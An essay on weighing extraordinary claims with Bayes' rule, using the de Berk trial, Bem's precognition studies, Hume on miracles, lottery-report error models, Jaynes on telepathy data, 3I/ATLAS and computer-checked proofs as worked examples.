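Elffers had calculated a p-value for each of the three wards and multiplied them together, but the product of several p-values is not a p-value. A nurse with an ordinary record might have p = 0.5 on each of three wards, which multiply to 0.125. The product shrinks with each added ward, so she would look guilty if she worked on enough of them. The statistician Ronald Fisher devised the textbook correction, which turns a product k of three p-values into k × [1 − ln k + (ln k)²/2]. For the ordinary nurse, this gives 0.66. Gill and colleagues write that Fisher's method would have given about 1 in 1,000 for de Berk. Applied directly to 1 in 342 million, the formula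 gives about 1 in 1.6 million, so their figure must involve some further correction.

Whichever number is right, it is the chance of the coincidence if de Berk was innocent. The probability that she was innocent also depends on how common serial murder by nurses is, and it is very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one nurse in a million is a serial killer, and that such a nurse would certainly produce figures like these. If the chance of the coincidence is 1 in 1,000, the odds that de Berk was a killer are still only about 1 to 1,000. In a country with 100,000 nurses, we should expect about a hundred innocent ones to have a record at least that bad.

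At 1 in 342 million, the same calculation gives odds of 342 to 1 that she was guilty. But this assumes that luck and murder are the only two explanations. Elffers himself told the court that she might instead have been a bad nurse, had harder shifts than her colleagues, or been set up. The judges rejected the first two explanations and did not discuss the third.

The figures were wrong. People who already believed they were dealing with a serial killer had hurriedly compiled the data from the children's ward. They left out some events because those events weren't "unexplained", and moved others from one shift to the next. When one incident on de Berk's list turned out to have happened while she was on holiday, it was no longer counted as an incident. If an innocent nurse had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring such a record through biased record-keeping, the shift figures alone could not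 raise odds of one in a million above 1 to 1,000.

The judges who upheld her conviction in 2004 wrote that their verdict rested on medical evidence and that statistical calculations played no part in it. But several medical experts had classified incidents as suspicious because she was present. Their opinions were not independent of the shift figures, so combining the two counted some evidence twice. A court acquitted her in 2010, after the toxicological evidence in a key death was discredited, and the judges said that medical errors had shortened the patients' lives.

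### Running Bayes' rule backwards

The prior of one in a million for a murderous nurse was made up, and this is a common difficulty. People who can agree about the data often can't agree about the prior. In 1950 the British statistician I. J. Good suggested reversing the calculation. Instead of choosing a prior and working out what to believe, we choose a conclusion and work out what prior it would take to get there:

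prior odds needed = posterior odds wanted / likelihood ratio

*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) explains Good's own example, which concerned extrasensory perception (ESP). Someone tries to guess random digits from 0 to 9. A perfect psychic would get every one right, while an ordinary person has a 1 in 10 chance each time, so n correct guesses in a row have a likelihood ratio of 10ⁿ in favor of ESP. After three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds on ESP were below 1 to 1,000 can still think it probably doesn't exist. After twenty, this requires prior odds below 1 to 10²⁰, and anyone who holds such low odds should be able to explain why.

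Good also used imaginary results to help people discover their own priors. If you think six correct guesses would leave you undecided, your prior odds must be about one in a million. This works less well than it appears to, because people who are unmoved by a long run of correct guesses may suspect a trick. If the chance of a trick is 1 in 1,000, three correct guesses have a likelihood ratio of 500 and twenty have one of 1,000, so the last seventeen only double it. Someone who remains doubtful after twenty correct guesses therefore needn't have a prior anywhere near 1 in 10²⁰.

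The point of working backwards is to state the required prior openly, so that others can judge whether anyone could reasonably hold it. Some statisticians object that the method lets people choose whichever prior gives the answer they want, which would be cheating if they hid their choice. Stating the prior openly also partly answers the reader of The NESS who feared that a skeptic could set it just low enough to dismiss the evidence.

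A related method asks how skeptical someone would have to be about the *size* of an effect. It starts from a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, running from L to U on one side of zero. The skeptic's prior is a bell curve centred on no effect. Held (2018), in *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility*, gives the formula for how narrow it must be to make the finding no longer significant. The skeptic must have been 95% sure that the effect lay between −S and S, where

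S = (U − L)² / (4√(UL))

Held and colleagues discuss seven trials of corticosteroids in hospital patients with COVID-19. Together, the trials suggest that the drugs multiply the odds of death by 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.82. On a logarithmic scale, the formula gives S ≈ 0.13. To remain unconvinced, a doctor would need to have been 95% sure beforehand that steroids would change the odds of death by no more than about 14% in either direction. A doctor with good reasons for this belief could state them for others to examine.

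When a finding is unexpected, there may be no earlier research against which to judge the skeptic's prior. Held proposes calling such a finding credible if the data clearly conflict with the prior needed to dismiss it. At the usual 95% level, this requires a p-value below 0.0056, which is much stricter than 0.05.

That is a sensible standard for a surprising drug trial, but it is far too weak for telepathy. The method assumes a skeptic who doubts that the effect is large, while someone with a prior of one in a million doubts that there is any effect at all. A result with p = 0.0056 gives a likelihood ratio of only about 47, even for a hypothesis that predicted the observed effect exactly.

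### Bem's precognition experiments

All of these issues came up in a dispute that began in 2011, when the social psychologist Daryl Bem published *Feeling the Future*, which reported nine experiments on whether people can sense the future. Bem took well-known psychological effects and reversed the order of events, so that the supposed cause came after the response. More than 1,000 Cornell University students took part.

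In the first experiment, 100 students each guessed 36 times which of two curtains on a computer screen had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture's position at random, and only after the student had guessed. When the picture was erotic, the students were right 53.1% of the time. For other pictures they were right 49.8% of the time, as one would expect by chance.

The last two experiments tested memory. Students saw 48 words and then typed as many as they could remember. Afterwards, the computer picked 24 of the words at random and had the students practise them. In the earlier test, the students had remembered slightly more of the words they later practised than of the other 24.

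Bem found statistically significant results in eight of the nine experiments. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, which is typical for psychology. To rule out a fault in the random numbers, he replaced the students in the first experiment with random number generators, and the hit rates were 49.5%, 50.4% and 49.5%.

Wagenmakers and colleagues made three objections. The first was that Bem had explored his data before testing them. The first experiment included several kinds of picture, and only the erotic ones showed an effect. If people had done well with the pleasant pictures, or badly with the unpleasant ones, he might have offered a different explanation. Since nobody knows how many possibilities he considered, his p-values are too small by an unknown amount.

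They also thought precognition had a very low prior, because nobody has found a mechanism for it and casinos still make money. They calculated that a roulette player as accurate as Bem's students, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million euros before going broke. For illustration, they set the prior at 10⁻²⁰. A perfect experiment with a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise this to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is still negligible.

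Finally, they replaced Bem's p-values with Bayes factors. The table shows their results, inverted so that numbers above 1 favour precognition and numbers below 1 favour no effect.

| Experiment | Participants | What Bem tested | Result | p | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Guessing where an erotic picture will appear | 53.1% correct | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 150 | Choosing the image that avoids an unpleasant picture | 51.7% | 0.009 | 1.1 |
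| 3 | 100 | Judging a picture faster if a matching word follows it | 15.0 milliseconds faster | 0.006 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 100 | The same, with words chosen to suit each picture | 16.5 milliseconds faster | 0.023 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 100 | Preferring the unpleasant picture that will be flashed repeatedly | 53.1% | 0.014 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 150 | The same | 51.8% | 0.037 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 150 | The same with erotic pictures (prediction: below 50%) | 48.2% | 0.04 | 0.3 |
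| 7 | 200 | Preferring a picture that repetition will make boring (prediction: below 50%) | 49.1% | 0.096 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 100 | Remembering words practised after the test | 2.3% better on a weighted score | 0.029 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 50 | The same, with extra practice | 4.2% better | 0.002 | 5.9 |

Only the last experiment provides even moderately good evidence for precognition. Three of the ten tests provide moderate evidence against it, and the other six provide almost no evidence either way.

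### The prior on existence and the prior on size

A Bayes factor doesn't depend on the prior probability that precognition exists, so someone with a prior of 10⁻²⁰ and someone with a prior of one half could both use the numbers in the table. But a Bayes factor does depend on a prior about how large the effect would be if it existed. The 21 possible biases of Etz's coin were a prior of this kind.

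Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011), in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, criticized the prior on effect size that Wagenmakers and colleagues had used, a standard default that assumes very little about the effect. If precognition exists, this default gives a probability of 57% to an effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations in either direction, and 6% to one larger than 10. There was little reason to expect effects that large, since most effects in psychology are around 0.2 or 0.3 and earlier experiments on psychic abilities had reported similar figures.

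They proposed a bell-curve prior centred on zero, with a 90% probability that the effect is no larger than 0.5 in either direction. With this prior, five of the nine experiments gave at least moderately good evidence for precognition, and the combined Bayes factor was 13,669. When they kept the shape of the default prior but narrowed it to match their own, the combined Bayes factor was 1,964.

On this point Bem and his co-authors had the better argument. If people could see the future well enough to produce an effect size of 0.8, casinos would surely have noticed by now, so a skeptic who accepts the casino argument should expect any precognition to be weak. The default prior puts most of its weight on large effects that this skeptic has already ruled out.

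A Bayes factor of 13,669 in favor of precognition doesn't show that precognition is real, because it raises prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 only to about 1 to 73. Bem and colleagues calculated that a skeptic would need a prior for precognition of 10⁻⁸ or lower to stay about 95% sure that there is no effect. This assumes that the hypothesis allows effects only in the direction Bem predicted, which makes the evidence for it stronger. They regarded such a prior as very strong skepticism, but it doesn't seem unreasonable for a claim that information can travel backwards in time.

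Another problem is that Bem and his co-authors multiplied the Bayes factors from separate experiments. We can do this with ordinary likelihood ratios if the hypotheses are fixed and the experiments are independent. With Bayes factors, each experiment also gives us information about the size of the effect, so we should update the prior on size before analysing the next one. Multiplying the separate factors leaves out these updates. In one example with a true effect of 0.2, four experiments with 100 observations each have Bayes factors that multiply to about 11 to 1 *against* an effect, while pooling the same data gives 54 to 1 in favour. Bem and his co-authors justified the multiplication by assuming that the sizes of the nine effects were independent of one another, which is odd if the effects all come from the same ability.

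The psychologists Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey combined Bem's experiments by assuming one common effect size. They analysed each kind of material separately and included the unsuccessful results that Bem had left out of his final tally. They excluded experiments 5 to 7 because it was unclear which direction the effect should take. The Bayes factor was 1.57 for erotic material, 3.23 for neutral material, and about 40 for emotional but non-erotic material. They thought 40 was noteworthy but far too small. Someone who began at odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against the effect would still be at 25,000 to 1 against.

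Wagenmakers and colleagues said that enough data could overcome even their prior of 10⁻²⁰ for precognition. They calculated that if about 2,000 people performed as well as the students in Bem's first experiment, the Bayes factor would be around 10²⁴, and they would firmly believe in precognition, provided the experimenters had planned everything in advance and taken the utmost care. But no amount of care could make the chance of an undetected mistake smaller than 1 in 10²⁰, so with a prior that low, one laboratory's data could never be enough, however many people it tested.

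Bem recognized this difficulty and kept his methods and statistics simple because of it. He wrote that people who doubt psychic abilities might more logically suspect "some unknown flaw or artifact" in a complicated experiment than accept its result.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

In *Correcting the Past* (2012), Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues repeated the memory experiments seven times with 3,289 participants and found no effect. Across all attempts to repeat these experiments, including those by other groups, the average effect was 0.04, which is not statistically different from zero. *Failing the Future* (2012) describes three more unsuccessful attempts and notes that Bem's larger experiments tended to find smaller effects. The effect was 0.42 in his experiment with 50 people and 0.09 in the one with 200. We would expect this pattern if a researcher sometimes stopped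 collecting data once the results looked good, but it doesn't prove that Bem did so.

Wagenmakers ran a replication too, with 100 people in 200 sessions. According to *From Discovery to Justification*, the data were 6.2 times as probable with no effect as with one.

Bem and three co-authors then collected 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a Bayes factor of 1.4 billion. That is more than enough by the simple threshold, since it would turn odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against into about 1,400 to 1 in favour. In the Center for Open Science's *Bem is Back* (2014), a skeptic recalls colleagues asking whether such overwhelming statistics had changed his mind. They didn't have to, because researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. Like a faulty machine, this bias produces good results whether or not the claim is true. Pinker cites a reanalysis by the psychologist Daniel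 Lakens, who corrected for unpublished failures, estimated the effect at 0.008 standard deviations, and could not rule out zero.

The dispute needed an experiment in which error and selective reporting were much less likely, and the Transparent Psi Project tried to provide one. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) describe how 15 researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it agreed on the design in advance. Several laboratories then repeated his first experiment, with 18 erotic and 18 other pictures per person. Their computers sent each result straight to a public archive that the researchers could not secretly alter, and outside auditors checked the work. Participants correctly guessed the position of the erotic pictures 49.89% of the time.

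Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, used the same procedures in three studies with a total of 26,483 participants. In the first, people were right in 49.48% of 37,836 trials. The likelihood ratio for these trials is about 10⁴² in favour of "no effect" over "people are right 53.1% of the time, as Bem found". The ceiling applies here as well, because a programming fault that scrambled the answers would also have given a result near 50%, though the same thing would have to have happened to the Transparent Psi Project too. The results cannot exclude a much smaller effect, such as 50.1%, so believers can keep a high prior on the existence of precognition by lowering the effect size they expect.

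The three studies also illustrate how little a significant p-value can mean. Because 49.48% is slightly below chance, the researchers ran a second study, with 127,000 trials, to test whether people were somehow avoiding the right answer. As predicted, people were right only 49.65% of the time (p = 0.013). Even a hypothesis that had predicted exactly 49.65% would have been favored over chance by a likelihood ratio of only about 22. The effect disappeared in a third study, with 217,800 trials, where people were right 50.07% of the time. Walleczek and colleagues could not identify the cause of the second study's result, but they thought a false positive was more plausible than a psychic ability.

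## Why the evidence must be specific to the claim

Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself (quoted in full in Millican 2025, *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles*). On a quick reading, this means we should reject any report of an event that is less probable than a mistake by the witness. Richard Price objected in *Four dissertations* (1767) that we believe reports of very improbable events all the time, such as lottery results. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 483,201 has won a lottery with a million tickets. That ticket had a one in a million chance of winning, and newspapers misprint numbers far more often than that, yet hardly anyone would doubt the report.

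We do much the same whenever a stranger tells us their name. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu puts the prior odds on someone having his name at 1 to 1,000,000, which he considers generous. After hearing him say it, most people would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license says the same. If so, saying his name had a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits. (One bit doubles the odds, and doubling them 24 times multiplies them by about 17 million.)

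If Xu can supply that much evidence in a second by saying his name, why can't he do the same for telepathy by saying he once read somebody's mind?

### Where the false reports fall

How strongly a report supports a claim depends on what people say when they are wrong. Suppose N lottery tickets are equally likely to win, and the newspaper prints a wrong number with probability e. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the N − 1 wrong numbers.

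If ticket k won, the probability that the paper prints k is 1 − e. If some other ticket won, the paper prints k only if it makes a mistake and that mistake happens to land on k, which has a probability of e/(N − 1). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (1 − e)(N − 1) / e

The prior odds on ticket k were 1 to N − 1. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio makes N − 1 cancel:

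posterior odds = (1 − e) / e

The size of the lottery therefore makes no difference. If the paper is wrong 1% of the time, the odds that it has the right number are 99 to 1, whether there are ten tickets or a million. Adding tickets makes each number less likely to win, but also less likely to appear by mistake.

Now suppose that all the paper's mistakes produce the same number, k. If another ticket won, the probability that the paper prints k is now e instead of e/(N − 1). The likelihood ratio falls to (1 − e)/e, and the posterior odds become

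posterior odds = (1 − e) / (e(N − 1))

Suppose a newspaper misreports the winning lottery number 1% of the time and prints the same number whenever it makes a mistake. With a million tickets, the odds that this number is correct when it appears are 99 to 999,999, or about 1 to 10,000. The paper still prints the right number 99% of the time, but a reader who sees this particular number should be almost certain that it is wrong.

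Counting cases gives the same results. In 100 million draws, we would expect ticket 483,201 to win 100 times and the paper to report 99 of those wins correctly. We would expect the paper to make 999,999 mistakes in the draws that other tickets won.

| How the mistakes fall | True reports that 483,201 won | False reports that 483,201 won | Odds that a report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all the wrong numbers | 99 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
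| 1 in 10,000 on 483,201 | 99 | 100 | about even |
| All on 483,201 | 99 | 999,999 | about 1 to 10,000 |

The middle row is the most worrying because the report is no better than a coin toss even if only one mistake in 10,000 favours this ticket. To judge a claim, we need to know both how often its source is right and how often the source's errors produce that particular claim.

This suggests a better reading of Hume's test, which compares the probability of the event with that of the specific false report. The probability that ticket 483,201 wins and the paper correctly reports it is about one in a million. The probability that another ticket wins and the paper wrongly names this one is only one in 100 million, if errors are equally likely to name any losing ticket. The false report is less likely, so Hume's test supports Price's conclusion that we should believe the newspaper. Price's lottery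 example refutes only the cruder rule of comparing the event's probability with the witness's overall error rate.

The better reading gives little support to reports of miracles. Only the holder of ticket 483,201 gains by inventing a win for it. But Price himself admitted that marvellous stories tempt people to deceive, and a person who wants to tell one has fairly few marvels to choose from.

### Honest strangers and famous names

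Several readers thought Xu had hidden something in his arithmetic. Duncan Sabien called it a drastic oversimplification. Guy Srinivasan suggested that Xu had assumed a world of good faith, where the only question is which name is right, and had left out the possibility that the speaker is lying.

Another reader observed that he would be suspicious if a stranger gave his name as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Suppose that one person in 1,000 gives a false name, and that a million names are about equally common. If the liars choose at random, we can be 99.9% sure that any name we hear is real. But if one false name in 1,000 is "Lee Kuan Yew", a man who introduces himself that way is about as likely to be lying as telling the truth. This is because liars have more reason to choose that name, even though its prior is the same as any other name's.

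Marcello Herreshoff objected that everyday evidence often makes an improbable hypothesis worth considering, but much less often makes a plausible one nearly certain. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forgery of a random victim's license, then looking at a license can never make us more than 99.9% sure of the holder's name. The lottery formula supports his conclusion, since the newspaper's report has a likelihood ratio of about 99 million and still leaves a 1% chance that the number is wrong.

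Low priors can't fully explain why we doubt extraordinary claims. Ronny Fernandez offered them as a simpler explanation, saying that truly extraordinary claims have priors far below one in a million, and many do. But in the formula for evenly spread mistakes, N cancels however large it is, so a report can overcome a prior of one in a trillion as easily as one in a thousand.

*Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of *Strong Evidence is Common*, describes an imagined conversation in which someone asks its author whether he is evil. His denial reassures nobody, because evil people say no too. He puts the prior odds that a person is evil at 1 to 10 and the likelihood ratio of the denial at less than 2. His serious point is that evidence tends to be strong when the source is mostly honest and the question has thousands or millions of possible answers, such as a name or the value of a mathematical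 expression. It tends to be weak when the source may be lying or foolish, especially if the question is yes-or-no.

In the derivation, the number of possible answers matters because a source's mistakes are spread among the wrong ones. With only two possible answers, every mistake must be the other answer, so a source that is right 99% of the time can never supply a likelihood ratio above 99. With a million answers, the same source can supply a ratio of about 99 million. Homer's manager considered only two causes of lateness, traffic and aliens, which implied that whenever Homer misreported a traffic jam, he would blame aliens. "Did you read her mind?" also has only two possible answers, so Xu's word is much weaker evidence about telepathy than about his name.

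### Unlikely and fishy

MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, distinguishes claims that are merely unlikely from claims that are also "fishy". Suppose someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals them face up, and they come out in a jumbled order. The prior probability of that exact order was about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but we believe it because we can see the cards. If they come out in perfect order, sorted by suit and running from two to ace within each suit, we should suspect that nobody shuffled them.

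A fair shuffle is as likely to produce the perfect order as the jumbled one, but we have another explanation for the perfect order. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the dealer only pretended to shuffle, and a one in ten chance that an unshuffled pack is in perfect order. The chance that both are true is one in 10⁷, compared with a one in 10⁶⁸ chance that a genuine shuffle produced this order, so the odds against a genuine shuffle are about 10⁶¹ to 1. A trick would not explain the jumbled order nearly as well, because the dealer had no reason to arrange the cards that way.

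MacAskill calls an outcome fishy if some alternative hypothesis that is not wildly improbable would make it reasonably likely. He takes the idea from the philosopher Paul Horwich, who called such events "surprising" in 1982. MacAskill uses it to argue against the claim that we live at the most influential time in history.

An order can be fishy without having a visible pattern. If a magician has sealed a prediction in an envelope and it matches the jumbled order card for card, that order is as fishy as the perfect one, because we now know of someone who could have wanted this order and arranged it.

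Which belief a fishy outcome should make us give up depends on the case. We can see the cards, so we keep our belief about their order and drop our belief in the shuffle. In other cases we should doubt our eyes. A reader of Xu imagined waking up on a bus. The exact scene he sees on opening his eyes had almost no chance of occurring, but ordinarily he accepts it without a thought. If the other passengers all look like dead American presidents, he has some reason to wonder whether he is awake.

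A speaker can become less believable with each story. The philosopher Robert Fogelin described a man named Henry, who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities, and argued that the low prior of such meetings is enough to make his testimony unbelievable. Lydia McGrew disagrees in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, arguing that it is crucial that Henry tells several stories about events that would have happened independently, as if the same person kept winning the lottery.

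Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Henry met any particular celebrity he mentions, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that he makes up such stories. After one story, the odds that he is honest are about 10 to 1, because a real meeting is ten times as probable as a habit of lying. A second independent meeting makes the honest explanation 100 times less probable, but a liar can easily invent a second story, so the odds become 1 to 10. After a third story, they are 1 to 1,000. Each meeting has the same prior, and a listener who believed the first story was right to believe it. If Henry turns out to work in a film studio, the meetings aren't independent, and he could tell a dozen such stories without arousing much suspicion.

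### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the maxim

In 2007 the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about when to say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Hanson thought the maxim was appropriate where people too easily make claims more extreme than their evidence justifies. Yudkowsky thought it was appropriate whenever a claim has a very low prior, even if the speaker is honest and careful.

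Hanson's starting point was that an unusual statement is often strong evidence for itself. Most people would not say that two airliners had just flown into famous buildings unless they had good reason to believe it. A physicist who joined the discussion had received this news by email on 11 September 2001. He believed it at once because the text seemed to come from the Czech Press Agency, and he couldn't imagine the agency inventing such a thing.

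In *Some Claims Are Just Too Extraordinary*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not believe a person who said their coffee was violating conservation of angular momentum, a basic law about rotating objects. He might believe the same report in *Physics Today* if at least three groups had replicated it. He also argued that people are less likely to lie about physics-defying coffee than about a death in the family, and said he had never heard of anyone telling the coffee lie. We still believe the report of a death and not the report about the coffee, so the difference must come from the prior.

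In the comments, the argument for Hanson's side was that blaming the hypothesis is misleading because the more fundamental problem is that some types of people are too gullible about some types of extreme claim. People having a "crazy moment" are especially likely to say extreme things, and academic communities can have such moments too.

Both views fit within Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky is talking about the prior odds, and Hanson is talking about the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of hearing the claim if it is false. The lottery example supports Hanson's view, because we believe the newspaper even though the prior is tiny. The coffee example supports Yudkowsky's, because false reports can be very rare and still far outnumber true ones. If only one person in ten million would ever falsely report such a thing, but the chance that the law really failed in their cup is one in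 10¹⁵, false reports are 100 million times as common as true ones.

Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* uses the word "extraordinary" as Yudkowsky does, and lists possible bad reasons for believing a claim among the things that do not make it extraordinary. This usage is sensible, but it means that the evidence for an extraordinary claim may look ordinary, like a number in a newspaper.

Hanson tried to make the dispute more precise in *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*. He imagined someone making a claim about the size of the next disaster. The probability that a disaster exceeds size x is proportional to x⁻ᵛ, so large disasters are rarer than small ones, and a higher v makes them rarer still. If y is the logarithm of the size, its prior is proportional to e⁻ᵛʸ, which is easier to work with.

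The claimer receives a noisy signal s, which follows a bell curve around the true y with standard deviation d. Since large disasters are rare, a signal of a large one has probably erred upwards. His best estimate is therefore a little lower than the signal:

z = s − vd²

(Hanson writes the correction as dv, which is right only if d is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.)

The claimer then announces an estimate z′, which may differ from z. He is rewarded with attention in proportion to the size he announces, a × z′, and for accuracy by an amount that shrinks as z′ moves away from z. He isn't perfectly rational, so he sometimes announces numbers that don't serve him best, but less often when r, his degree of rationality, is high. His announcements therefore follow a bell curve centred on z + ad², with variance d²/r. The upward shift of ad² comes from his desire for attention,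 and the scatter comes from his irrationality.

A listener who knows all this can work backwards from the announcement to the best estimate of y:

best estimate = z′ − ad² − vd²/r

The first correction removes the exaggeration, which was Hanson's concern. The second accounts for the rarity of large disasters, which was closer to Yudkowsky's concern. If a, v and d are all 1 and r is 2, the listener should subtract 1 for exaggeration and 0.5 for rarity. That means dividing the claimed size by about 4.5 on the original scale, so a forecast of 9,000 deaths becomes about 2,000.

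The exaggeration correction is larger whenever a is greater than v/r. Hanson believed this is usually so in practice, but said he had not shown it. In the model, the second correction shrinks to zero as the claimer becomes more rational, because he has already allowed for the rarity of large disasters in his estimate, and a listener who allowed for it again would count the prior twice.

Hanson also noted that the corrections don't depend on how improbable the claim is, so a forecast of nine million deaths is also divided by 4.5. Yudkowsky disputed the assumptions behind this result. He pointed out that attention doesn't keep growing with the size of a claim, since an environmental researcher who announced that the greenhouse effect would destroy the galaxy would meet only disbelief. He also said that extraordinary claims tend to break a general rule, whereas Hanson's disasters differ only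 in size. This second objection seems decisive for cases like the coffee, because Hanson's model can be used to work out how far to discount a forecaster who exaggerates but includes no hypothesis under which a law of physics fails.

### When the evidence helps a rival more

In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a famous example of overwhelming data that should not convince a skeptic. The British mathematician Samuel Soal had run telepathy experiments in which a woman named Gloria Stewart tried to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. Luck alone should have made about 7,420 of her 37,100 guesses correct, but Soal reported 9,410. Jaynes calculated the probability of this score by luck as about 10⁻¹³⁹.

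If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations for the data, anyone whose prior for telepathy wasn't absurdly close to zero would have to believe in it. Jaynes wrote that experiments of this kind could never convince him. He said this wasn't dogmatism, because he didn't set his prior for telepathy at zero. He could think of many other explanations, including mistakes and deception, and he found each more plausible than telepathy.

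Suppose that the prior probability of deception was 1 in 1,000 and that of telepathy was 1 in a billion, and that either would produce this score. The score nearly rules out luck, but it raises the probabilities of deception and telepathy by the same factor, so deception remains a million times as probable as telepathy. Soal had collected very strong evidence against luck but no evidence for telepathy over deception.

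In 1978 Betty Markwick found strong signs of cheating in Soal's earlier experiments with Basil Shackleton. Soal had apparently added extra digits to the lists of targets, and those digits nearly always matched Shackleton's guesses.

Ricochet's *Halloween Horror*, an essay on Jaynes, points out that we usually rely on other people's reports of evidence rather than seeing it ourselves. As a result, two people can hear the same report, reason correctly and end up further apart. Suppose Ann gives telepathy a prior of 1% and deception 0.1%, while Ben gives telepathy one in a million and deception 1%. Both then hear a report that rules out luck. Ann now thinks telepathy is about 91% probable, while Ben is 99.99% sure that somebody cheated. Their gap on telepathy has grown from about one percentage point to about 91.

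Ricochet adds that the more extraordinary the reported evidence seems, the more we should suspect an error or a trick. An impressive report can even make a claim less probable. Ben might think that a real telepath would score this well only once in 1,000 attempts, whereas a cheat could do it every time. The report would then lower his probability for telepathy from one in a million to about one in ten million. People call such a result too good to be true, but they can judge this only if they have some idea of how good a true result would be.

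The rival explanation doesn't have to involve dishonesty. In July 2025 a survey telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third interstellar object astronomers had seen passing through the solar system. The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb and two colleagues soon asked whether it might be alien technology, and Loeb published a growing list of its anomalies. The object's path lay within about five degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit, it had a jet pointing towards the Sun, and its gas contained a surprising amount of nickel compared with iron. NASA and most astronomers concluded it was a comet.

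Loeb put the probability of the alignment by chance at 0.2%. That figure is about right if every direction is equally likely, because about 0.2% of orbits would then lie within five degrees of the planets' plane and run in the opposite direction to the planets, as this one did. Even if an alien craft was certain to take such a path, the alignment could give a likelihood ratio of only about 500. Nobody knows which path aliens would take, and an orbit in the same direction as the planets would presumably have looked just as suspicious. Allowing for that halves the ratio to about 250. A path straight over the Sun's poles might also have looked suspicious, which would lower the ratio further.

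The odd chemistry is weaker evidence because an unusual comet is an obvious alternative explanation. Astronomers had seen only one clear comet from another star before, so they had little idea how much such comets vary. The next table uses invented numbers and assumes, in the alien hypothesis's favor, that a spacecraft would be as likely as an unusual comet to give off strange gas.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the odd chemistry | Posterior |
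|---|---|---|---|
| Comet like those from our own solar system | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| Comet with an unusual composition | 10% | 1 in 10 | 92% |
| Alien spacecraft | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 109,000 |

The chemistry makes both the spacecraft and the unusual comet about nine times as probable as before, so the unusual comet is still 100,000 times as probable as the spacecraft. An anomaly counts against the explanation that failed to predict it, and the probability that explanation loses goes mostly to its most plausible rivals. Evidence would favour a spacecraft over any comet only if the object did something that comets practically never do, such as sending a radio message or changing course sharply without giving off gas.

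### Announced proofs and checked proofs

Mathematics offers a clean comparison because the same claim can come with very different kinds of evidence. People often announce proofs of famous conjectures. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of attempts to settle whether P equals NP, a central question about which problems computers can solve quickly, and by 2016 it had more than a hundred entries. Some authors claimed to prove that P equals NP and others that it doesn't, so a large share must have been wrong.

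Mistaken announcements of proofs cluster around a few famous problems. Solving one of these would bring fame that proving an obscure lemma would not, so they attract overconfident amateurs and some overconfident professionals. A false proof of a famous conjecture, like a correct one, may be long and hard to follow, and its author will usually be sincere.

A proof checker is a computer program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. An author's reputation or confident tone doesn't affect the result, and the checker catches gaps that a tired referee might miss. It usually rejects a proof that contains a mistake.

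Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 announced proofs of a famous conjecture is correct, and that one wrong proof in ten survives a first reading by an expert. Surviving that reading has a likelihood ratio of about 10, which raises the odds that the proof is correct to only about 1 to 100. If a checker accepts only one wrong proof in a million, its acceptance raises the same prior to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

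A mathematician can reasonably wait for more evidence if a company only announces that its software has settled a famous conjecture in a few days. But if the company publishes a computer-checked proof, nobody needs to judge how reliable the software is, because the checker would have rejected any step that didn't follow.

Readers still have to check exactly what the theorem states, because the checker can't do that for them. This takes much less work than reading the proof. The September theorem includes an outside force, so it doesn't show that a fluid can blow up without one. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a separate proof of that in November of that year, with heavy help from AI.

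### When more witnesses help

Few claims outside mathematics come with a proof, so people look for more witnesses instead. In the earlier lottery with a million tickets, two newspapers, each wrong 1% of the time, might both report that ticket 483,201 won. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly across the losing tickets, the odds that they are right are about 9.8 billion to 1. Both papers will be wrong in about one draw in 10,000, but they will hardly ever print the same wrong number.

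Now suppose there is a 1% chance that both papers copied the number from the same news agency, which is also wrong 1% of the time. The odds fall from 9.8 billion to 1 to about 9,800 to 1, so even a small chance of a common source removes nearly all the benefit of the second paper. If we knew they shared a source, the odds would be back at 99 to 1, and a hundred more papers with the same source would not change them.

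Agreement on a detail that nobody could have guessed is therefore very strong evidence that something connects the reports. Both witnesses may have seen the event, or one may have told the other about it, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone. That is why detectives question witnesses separately and ask about details that didn't appear in the newspapers.

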